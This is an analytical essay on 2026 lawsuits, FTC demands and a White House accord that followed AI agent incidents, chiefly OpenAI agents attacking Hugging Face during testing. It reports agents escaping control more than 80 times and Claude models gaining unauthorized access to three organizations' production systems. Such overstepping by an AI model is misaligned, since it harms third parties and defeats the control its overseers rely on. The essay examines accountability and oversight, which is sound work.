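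According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 comparable attacks, but some of the incidents may have harmed nobody. IBTimes UK points out that these are losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks.

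Bonta says he cannot tell how serious the incidents were because OpenAI has refused to describe them all in detail. His office subpoenaed the company in September. It says OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" describing selected incidents. If that is accurate, OpenAI has admitted to a large number of incidents but withheld the information the state would need to judge them. A lawsuit gives California another way to get that information, because the state can demand documents and question employees under a judge's supervision.

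OpenAI's total may also make other developers less willing to count their own losses of control. A company that looks for these incidents and reports them creates evidence against itself, while a less careful rival may have no records to hand over. California could reduce this problem by seeking heavier penalties for concealment than for incidents that a developer reports promptly.

### California's financial stake

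California had more to lose from this lawsuit than most states would. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report which found that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The investment helped turn a multibillion-dollar budget deficit into a surplus.

Bonta was the first official to sue, which is good evidence against the simplest version of the pessimistic view, that financial dependence reliably prevents enforcement. If it did, he would have been among the last. His suit is weaker evidence that California would accept a serious loss, because filing a complaint does not stop OpenAI from raising money or paying taxes in the state, and Bonta can still settle on terms that protect both. Voters also elect California's attorney general separately from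 its governor, so the official who decides whether to sue does not have to balance the budget.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also cited the reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with Bonta's office.

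Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had also gained unauthorized access to the production systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration. Two of the organizations had not noticed the access. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, Bonta said in September that his office was examining both companies, but he has sued only OpenAI over the hacking.

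Suing OpenAI first may be unfair and still not give the company a defense. A speeding driver cannot escape a ticket by pointing out that others were speeding too, and prosecutors often start with the case that has the best evidence. California alleges that OpenAI's agents kept attacking for days, and that the company missed earlier signs and then obstructed the investigation. These allegations could justify suing it first. If Bonta never acts against another developer with a similar record, the complaint about unequal treatment will be more convincing.

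At a *New York Times* conference, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident a complete mistake but rejected California's account of it, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). He defended "iterative deployment", the gradual release of models so that developers can learn from the models' behavior in the real world. This is a reasonable argument for releasing a model to users before every risk is known, but a much weaker excuse for an internal test, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

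A stronger defense would be that nobody could have foreseen the attack. Altman said a member of his safety team had told him that nobody in the world had seen anything like it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also called it "very weird and unprecedented" in an August interview with CBS News. California answers that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that these models could behave destructively and deceptively. The first attack of its kind can still be foreseeable, especially to the company that was testing for the ability to carry it out. The missed signs damage this defense more than the general warnings do, because they would have shown OpenAI that these particular tests were going wrong.

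### The autonomy defense and SB 53

Since January 2026, a California law, Assembly Bill 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore cannot avoid liability in a California damages case merely by showing that no employee chose Hugging Face as a target.

Assembly Bill 316 still lets a defendant argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its conduct did not cause the harm or that someone else was partly at fault, so developers are not liable for everything their systems do. The law applies to cases in which AI allegedly harmed the plaintiff, so it would fit a suit by Hugging Face better than a claim that OpenAI misled the public. Because it is a state law, it does not solve the intent problem in a federal CFAA prosecution.

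The title page of Bonta's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute but not SB 53, California's frontier AI transparency law, which might seem an even better fit. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

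SB 53's definitions may explain this. Its incident-reporting duty covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A serious intrusion into a company's servers can fall well short of those thresholds. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another law as an "unlawful" business practice. The alleged violations of OpenAI's own policies would matter most to that argument, provided those policies were part of the framework OpenAI published under SB 53.

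### How large the penalty could be

California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant, Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reported. Suppose that a court treats each of the 80 reported losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

OpenAI's annualized revenue is reportedly near $70 billion, though the company has not confirmed the figure. That is about $133,000 a minute, so the penalty would equal about three minutes of revenue. The complaint also allows for 100 more defendants whom California has not yet named. If California added them all and proved all 80 violations against each defendant, the total would rise to $20.4 million, or about two and a half hours of revenue.

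This penalty would be far too small to meet the deterrence condition, even if OpenAI were certain to pay it. The company says stronger security for testing and training has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Fortune (2026). Altman said OpenAI had moved a quarter of its product engineers to work exclusively on safety. Their salaries alone would soon exceed $400,000, so a developer that cared only about money would rather pay the penalty than take those precautions.

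The total penalty depends mostly on what a court counts as a violation. In *People v. Superior Court*, a 1973 case about encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court ruled that the number of violations of the false-advertising law depended on how many people heard the misrepresentations. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under that law and the Unfair Competition Law. Judges in that case had counted each misleading communication about pelvic mesh implants as a separate violation. If California proves that OpenAI deceived its users about safety, the state could ask the court to count one violation per user.

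The table compares possible ways of counting. The numbers of misled users are invented, and Hugging Face attributed the 17,000 actions to the intruders.

| What counts as one violation | Violations per defendant | Penalty for two defendants | Equivalent in OpenAI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reported loss of control | 80 | $400,000 | 3 minutes |
| An action during the attack on Hugging Face | 17,000 | $85 million | 11 hours |
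| A misled user | 1 million | $5 billion | 26 days |
| A misled user | 14 million | $70 billion | 1 year |

The penalty for misleading one million users would be about as large as Facebook's in 2019, and the penalty for misleading fourteen million, a little over a third of California's population, would equal a year of revenue.

Neither of the larger totals is likely. California would have to show which statements were misleading and how many people they reached, and most ChatGPT users have never read OpenAI's description of its test environments. The $2,500 is also a maximum, and judges must consider factors such as the seriousness of the misconduct and the defendant's assets in setting the amount. The constitutional ban on excessive fines would also limit the total. Still, the threat of counting by user gives California a much better bargaining position in a settlement than $400,000 would.

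### Disgorgement and an injunction

California also wants OpenAI to return money or property it acquired through unfair competition and to give up any profits from the misconduct. Giving up the profits could cost OpenAI far more than the basic penalty, but they would be hard to measure because OpenAI does not earn money directly from a test. The state would have to show how much sooner a product reached the market, or how much money OpenAI saved, because it tested models without adequate controls.

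An injunction could change how OpenAI tests its next model. California is seeking a court order that would make the company stop violating the law and test and develop its models safely, according to Mint. A judge could, for example, prohibit tests of offensive hacking until an outside specialist had inspected the test environment and confirmed that human monitors could stop the agents. Like the FAA's limit on Boeing's production, such an order would delay the company for as long as it failed to comply.

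The order's effectiveness would depend on its wording. An instruction to "test safely" would leave OpenAI and the state arguing about what safety requires, and few judges could settle that without expert help. A detailed order would be easier to enforce but could be outdated within months as models changed. The court would probably need to appoint a technical monitor who could propose new requirements.

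California law sets a penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of such an injunction and counts each day of continuing misconduct as a separate violation. That comes to about $2.2 million for a full year, which OpenAI could easily afford. A judge's power to hold the company and its executives in contempt would matter more.

Lawsuits can also be too slow to keep up with new models. Local governments sued over lead paint in 2000 and settled in 2019 for $305 million. California's case against OpenAI could be shorter, but frontier developers release new models every few months, so several generations could come out before even a two-year case ended. The state could ask for a preliminary injunction, which a judge could grant before trial if the state seemed likely to win and the danger justified acting early. Congress could also weaken the case before trial by preempting state law.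 When IBTimes UK described the suit in November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke California law or created a nuisance.

Other states have used less formal pressure. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency from OpenAI after the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A joint demand requires little from each office and could lead to a joint lawsuit, but OpenAI can answer a letter with the same blog posts it allegedly sent Bonta.

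### LASST and the problem of standing

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California state court on September 29, seven weeks before Bonta did. It wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. LASST argues in its complaint that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

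Before a court reaches that question, LASST may have to show that it has standing, the right to bring the case. In 2004 California voters restricted private suits under the Unfair Competition Law to plaintiffs who had lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST, which is a law nonprofit that objects to the attack.

LASST might still qualify to sue. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a doctors' group could sue an insurer because the group had diverted staff time to counter a policy that threatened its mission. LASST could argue that the hack also forced it to divert staff from other work. However, the doctors' group had done more than prepare a lawsuit, and the court made clear that litigation costs do not count. A group that mainly litigates may find it difficult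 to separate those costs from other diverted staff time.

If LASST fails on standing, the court will dismiss its suit without deciding whether OpenAI did anything wrong. Bonta does not face this obstacle because the law authorizes him to sue on behalf of the public. Outside groups can therefore lose even when they are right about the facts, which leaves enforcement to officials who can decide whether to act.

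Nonprofit groups have also brought a broader suit claiming that companies including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI knowingly build technology that poses catastrophic risks to humanity, according to CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*. The plaintiffs will likely find it even harder to establish standing, because they cannot point to an injury that has already happened and everyone on earth faces the same risk.

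### Suits over ChatGPT's effects on users

Most state litigation against OpenAI concerns harm to ChatGPT users, whose injuries are easier for a jury to understand. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, more than a month before the Hugging Face attack. The complaint names five OpenAI entities and contains ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026).

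Florida is seeking damages, disgorgement, an injunction against the practices described in its complaint, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's rate. The Florida Attorney General also asks the court to hold Altman personally liable for what the complaint calls reckless and willful conduct. That request could worry executives more than the corporate penalty, since a large personal judgment would matter even to a wealthy executive, while $10,000 is a small sum for OpenAI. However, Florida would have to prove that Altman himself played a part in the harm, and his position as chief executive is not enough to prove that.

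Florida also has a criminal investigation, which is unrelated to the hack and does not depend on the Justice Department. The Florida Attorney General announced that state prosecutors opened it after reviewing conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

By mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's harms to users. According to the Associated Press, the states allege that ChatGPT hurts children, gives adults dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the chatbot. Because each state can act independently, OpenAI cannot end its legal trouble by satisfying one of them. But the suits give it much less reason to secure its research systems, because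 it could settle them all by changing how ChatGPT talks to its users.

A federal judge in California ruled on December 3 in a group of lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where the attacker killed eight people in February 2026. British Columbia's government, a school district and private plaintiffs accuse OpenAI and Altman of failing to warn the police. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account in June 2025 for violating its rules on violent content, but had decided the conversations did not show an imminent and credible risk. The attacker later opened a second account.

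OpenAI asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to keep the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT sealed. It cited the Canadian police investigation, a US law on stored communications and privacy considerations in British Columbia. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Corley rejected all three arguments. No Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy, and British Columbia's government opposed it. She allowed redactions only for one person's name and for operational instructions on making explosives or other weapons, and ordered the rest filed publicly by December 8.

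Corley's order makes it harder for OpenAI to settle the case before the public learns what its systems told the attacker, but she did not decide whether the company should have called the police. A similar ruling in San Francisco could expose OpenAI's records of the other losses of control if Bonta obtains them first.

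## The FTC inquiry and the White House accord

OpenAI answered California's subpoena with blog posts and redacted messages, and the state sued. The federal government responded to the agent incidents with an accord and an investigation. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) points out that the FTC confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers one day after the signing.

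### What the FTC can demand

The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

The FTC has used this authority against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to secure consumers' data, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. A developer that lets hacking agents escape has also failed at security, but the organizations its agents enter may not be its customers. To call the testing unfair, the FTC would have to show that it injured consumers, for example because an intrusion exposed Hugging Face users'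 data.

The FTC can send a civil investigative demand to anyone who may have relevant information, and can require documents, written answers and testimony. The recipient can petition the agency to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce it.

A year earlier, the agency had used a milder measure when it ordered seven chatbot companies to report how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers (FTC, 2025). It issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it conduct studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose, according to National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders* (2026). The FTC had also opened a consumer-protection investigation of ChatGPT in the summer of 2023 (Fortune, 2024), but that investigation is not known to have led to a lawsuit.

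On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each, which it confirmed to CBS News. According to an Axios report cited in CBS's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the demands cover documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds marketing materials to the list. Investigators could use the marketing and incident records to compare what each company told customers with what its staff knew, which is the same comparison California needs to make to prove deception.

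On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that people at other AI companies received similar demands, but that the agency would not say whether OpenAI's executives were among them. By November 4 the FTC had announced no legal action against Anthropic or OpenAI and no dates for the testimony, and no later step is publicly known.

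Even a successful case might cost a developer little at first. As with Facebook in 2012, the FTC generally could not fine it for a first deceptive practice. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ruled that the agency cannot recover money through its main power to seek injunctions, though it can still recover money for consumers through a slower and narrower procedure. In the deterrence condition from the first section, F is therefore close to zero for a first violation, however high p is. The most the FTC can realistically expect from a first case is an order like Facebook's, which made the $5 billion penalty possible seven years later.

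An investigation itself can also burden a company. Anthropic told prospective investors that the FTC's inquiry could be expensive and could force it to change the design of its models, according to Infobae. At a Senate hearing on the agency's independence, one speaker complained that businesses often comply with the FTC because a public fight would damage their reputations, according to a transcript published by Tech Policy Press.

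### When the inquiry began

News reports date the start of the inquiry differently:

- Associated Press (2026) reported on September 30 that the FTC "has opened" an investigation, but added that according to the New York Post it had been underway for months.
- CBS News wrote that the agency launched it "this summer".
- NDTV Profit, relaying Reuters, reported that FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson began it before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, which was on July 21.
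- Infobae, which also cites Reuters, reports that the inquiry arose from a series of incidents that became public from July onward.

The first three accounts are compatible, since an inquiry that began in late June or early July would have started in summer, before OpenAI's disclosure, and been months old by September 30. Infobae's account is harder to reconcile with them. Perhaps the FTC started with harm to chatbot users and widened the inquiry to agents after July, though no official has said so.

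If the early date is right, neither the accord nor OpenAI's disclosure prompted the investigation, and at least 12 weeks passed before the first known binding demands in the inquiry. By contrast, the Commerce Department went from a phone call to a binding letter on Fable 5 in about four and a half hours.

### Ferguson's two roles

Ferguson told Reuters in September that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots cause. According to Infobae, he said reviews of the agents' logs showed that the agents had followed instructions, not acted on their own. He also suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable if the tests result in hacks, The News International reported. On this view, existing law is enough because a hack by an agent is the company's own act, carried out with a new tool.

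This position helps enforcers because developers can't excuse themselves by saying that an agent acted independently. A prosecutor could also use the position to argue that OpenAI intended the access to Hugging Face. But it understates the difference between an agent and an ordinary tool. Nobody is known to have told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI has told California that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If developers often cannot predict what their agents will do with an instruction, making them pay afterward helps only when the harm is small enough to compensate.

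Ferguson also serves on the White House's AI task force, as co-chair according to Infobae and as a member according to Engadget. Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4 to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The Force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due 120 days after the announcement, in early February 2027. Its members also include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic before the blacklisting. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development and describes the technology as vital to the national interest.

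The task force does some safety work, and has ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Infobae, after Anthropic and OpenAI delayed some of their reports. But Ferguson also has a job that requires him to promote the success of the companies he is investigating. An FTC chairman without such a job could leave the rivalry with China to others. Ferguson now shares part of the White House's B, the benefit it would lose by weakening a developer.

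The FTC has also lost its internal opposition. Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners in 2025, including Rebecca Slaughter, who had wanted to take Facebook to court. A federal court briefly reinstated her, but the Supreme Court stayed that ruling, Tech Policy Press reported. Only Ferguson and Mark Meador voted when the Commission approved a study of personalized pricing 2–0 in October 2026, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026). In the Facebook case, the public learned from the dissents what the settlement had left out. If the FTC settles with an AI developer on lenient terms or quietly closes its file, there may be no commissioner to object.

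Ferguson nevertheless sent the demands ten days after Trump announced the Force, which suggests that the administration's goals don't rule out all federal scrutiny. Public opinion may help explain why, since the agency would have risked a political backlash by ignoring the incidents. CBS News cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

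There is less evidence that the inquiry is being used as leverage. OpenAI received the same kind of document demand, and nothing public suggests that the FTC has asked Anthropic for anything except information. The suspicion is understandable, given the administration's feud with Anthropic. The demand for testimony from the company's executives also became public on the day Anthropic filed to sell shares, and the filing warned that the company would probably face disproportionate government scrutiny.

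### Why the FTC is looking at METR

METR is a research group that evaluates AI agents, and OpenAI and Anthropic have used it to analyze safety incidents. A senior FTC official told Reuters that the industry-wide inquiry also includes METR, according to Infobae.

Ordinary fact-finding could explain this. METR has examined some of the incidents the FTC wants to understand, and investigators who heard only from the developers could not check their account. The FTC could therefore question METR without suspecting it of wrongdoing. It may also want to know how independent the evaluations are, since developers cite them to reassure the public. Developers can restrict what an outside evaluator sees or stop working with that evaluator.

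But the official named METR alongside the two developers, as part of the inquiry rather than as a witness. Lawyers at a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars routinely handle 50-page demands, but answering one could take a small research group months. Other evaluators might decide that investigating an incident isn't worth the legal bills. Those that continue might keep fewer written records, and developers might share less with them. The FTC generally has to keep what it collects confidential, which reduces this last risk, but it can use the material in court.

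The contents of any FTC demand to METR would indicate the agency's motive. A request for incident logs and draft findings would fit an investigation of the developers, while a request for the names of METR's donors, or for its employees' opinions on slowing AI development, would look more like intimidation. No demand to METR has become public, so ordinary fact-finding remains the more likely explanation. Whatever the FTC's motive, the inquiry may still deter evaluators just as the White House wants every signatory of its accord to hire one. The agency could remove much of the worry by stating that METR is a source of evidence and not a target.

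### What the accord promises

Six executives signed the accord: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

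Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four commitments. CNA (2026) reported that administration officials met the companies more than two months later, on December 3, and agreed on dates.

| Commitment of September 29 | Date set on December 3 |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
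| An internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| An independent board committee that oversees the work | "Will aim to" meet by January 31, 2027 |

The accord has no legal force. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The text names no common auditor and no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch misuse of AI, but Duball noted that he left out the FTC.

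The December deadlines make the accord easier to check, because on January 1 anyone can ask a signatory to name its auditor. But a company can meet the deadline just by signing a contract, before the auditor has tested anything. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, and the commitments do not require it to publish the findings.

Zuckerberg defended the accord as a start. It could be quicker than legislation because Congress is deadlocked, and its text acknowledges that its steps may eventually belong in law. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger. The disagreement is partly about whether companies keep promises that nobody can enforce, and an earlier set of promises provides some evidence.

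### How companies kept their 2023 promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

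The average score was 53%. Apple had the lowest, 13.3%. Five of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord had also made the earlier commitments, and all of them except Nvidia did better than average:

| Signatory of the 2026 accord | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% |
| Meta | 20 | 66.7% |
| Nvidia | 15 | 50.0% |
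| xAI | Did not sign in 2023 | – |

The companies did worst at protecting model weights, which a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The study's abstract gives the average as 17% and its results section as 22.9%, but the company scores support the lower figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. Google and Amazon scored above zero but below those three, so they must have met one each:

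(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (16 × 3) = 8 ÷ 48 ≈ 17%

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, although the accord's second commitment is to empower an internal team. Only OpenAI and Anthropic were credited with sharing nonpublic information with the government. This suggests that companies readily keep promises that suit their business but are less reliable about those that cost money or give someone else power over a release.

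The scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would get zero. Most of the commitments did not require disclosure, and secrecy about security can be sensible. Wang and colleagues were also generous in places. They gave Meta credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

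The high scores don't show that the commitments changed companies' behavior, either. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69.0% and the next eight averaged 44.6%, but the researchers suspect the first group's business practices already matched the commitments better. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* also found it unclear whether companies had acted because of the pledge. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked the 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises. Only some said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

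Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role and allow the public to verify them. The accord's December dates make it more precise than the 2023 commitments. However, it repeats their main flaw, weak verification, because the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies.

### Whether a broken promise is deceptive

A company that signs the accord makes a public statement, and a false public statement can be deceptive even when no law required the company to make it. The FTC's first case against Facebook, over its privacy assurances, relied on this principle.

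The accord helps the FTC because it is worded as a promise. The signatories say they "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The text also connects the controls to trust among "customers and the public", so a company could not easily claim that customers were never meant to rely on the promise. A bank choosing an AI agent to work inside its systems, for example, would care whether the developer's controls had passed an outside audit.

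The specific promises would be the easiest to enforce. It is easy to establish whether a company has hired an independent auditor, but lawyers could argue for years about whether its controls are "robust". Read literally, the promise to ensure that models do not hack anyone would be broken by the next intrusion, but the company would answer that no reasonable customer takes such a statement as a guarantee. The FTC would have a better case if internal records showed that managers knew the controls did not work.

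To show deception, the FTC would need evidence that a company never intended to comply, or that it kept advertising its compliance after falling short. Missing a deadline would not be enough by itself. A company that sincerely planned to hire an auditor by December 31 but finished in February would have broken a promise without necessarily deceiving anyone when it signed. The phrase "will aim to" protects companies further, because a company whose board committee fails to meet in January can say that it tried.

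Ferguson would also have to be willing to accuse companies of breaking a promise they made to the president who appointed him chairman. State attorneys general could bring similar claims under their own consumer-protection laws, as California has done over OpenAI's earlier assurances. No enforcer is known to have brought such a case over the 2023 commitments, despite the low scores. If one succeeded, companies would probably respond with vaguer promises. Deception claims can therefore usefully supplement mandatory rules, but they would not replace them well.

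### The government's own testers

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department unit that evaluates frontier models before release, could check whether the companies' controls work. The White House took closer control of the center during 2026.

In April the White House asked the center's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign just days after he started. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the center to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out Trump's executive order on model testing. In August the White House decided to share its framework for vetting models only with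 participating companies, Fortune (2026) reported.

In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* cited two anonymous former government officials who said that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Their account is more credible because CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a separate October report by The Information that three senior officials from the center would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office.

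The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the center. It said in a statement that Trump had established the Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on risks and would ensure continued American leadership. A White House official had been more direct, telling The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department made it necessary to bring the center's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

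Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Supporters reply that closeness to the president could bring the center the prominence and money it needs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and it has no permanent director.

The center has always answered to a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss, so it never had the independence of a court. The end of publication is probably the greater loss, because outside researchers could check the center's published assessments by testing the same models. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders would now have little chance of detecting it if someone did.

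Under White House control, a center run by security officials may still be strict about cyberattacks and biological weapons, as the administration was with Fable 5, even if it is lenient about other dangers. Cairncross wanted security to count for more in evaluations, while David Sacks, the investor who advised Trump on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow new releases. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice worries that treating model safety as a national-security matter will push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

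Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asks what government testing is for if the largest companies hire their own evaluators. Government tests could check the findings of the auditors whom the accord's signatories choose and pay. But if the center's tests contradicted an auditor's report in 2027, the public would find out only if the White House allowed the results to be published or someone leaked them.

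## The federal effort to override state AI laws

The White House can tell its own testing center what to publish, but it does not control the states, whose legislatures and attorneys general have been readier to act against developers. It needs federal preemption to block state AI laws. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, quotes President Trump's November 2025 declaration that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed one, and the administration had relied on pressure instead.

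### The moratorium and the executive order

Republicans in Congress first tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill. The Senate removed it on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it once he knew he would lose. But he lacked the votes because several Republicans refused to take power from their own states. An attempt to override state AI laws through the annual defense bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

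Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband program from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The withheld money would come from what remains after a state has paid for new networks. The order could not preempt state laws itself. It therefore asked White House advisers to recommend legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws, a request described by Mitchell (2026) in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

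Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, treaties and federal laws override conflicting state law. A president's order can displace state law only if Congress or the Constitution has given him that power, and no statute gives him general power over state AI rules. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only within the powers Congress has delegated to them. Executive Order 14365 therefore instructs federal officials but does not itself override the state laws it targets, which stay in force until a legislature repeals them or a court blocks them.

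The order can still change what states do, much as an expected penalty changes what a company does. For example, if a state were due $400 million in leftover broadband money and its lawyers saw a 25% chance that the funding condition would survive in court, keeping a strict AI law would have an expected cost of $100 million. Legislators might decide that the law is not worth it.

The condition is legally doubtful. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. But the Court required Congress to state such conditions clearly, and Congress wrote no condition about AI laws into the broadband program. A state that sues might win, but it could wait years for the money. The condition is leverage as defined earlier, since the broadband law exists to connect homes to the internet and the administration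 is using it to change AI policy.

The task force can argue in court that a state law burdens interstate commerce too heavily or conflicts with existing federal law. The first argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped stalls, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A weak suit can still undermine a state law without winning, because it costs the state money and leaves companies unsure whether they will have to comply.

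### Utah, Colorado and the FTC

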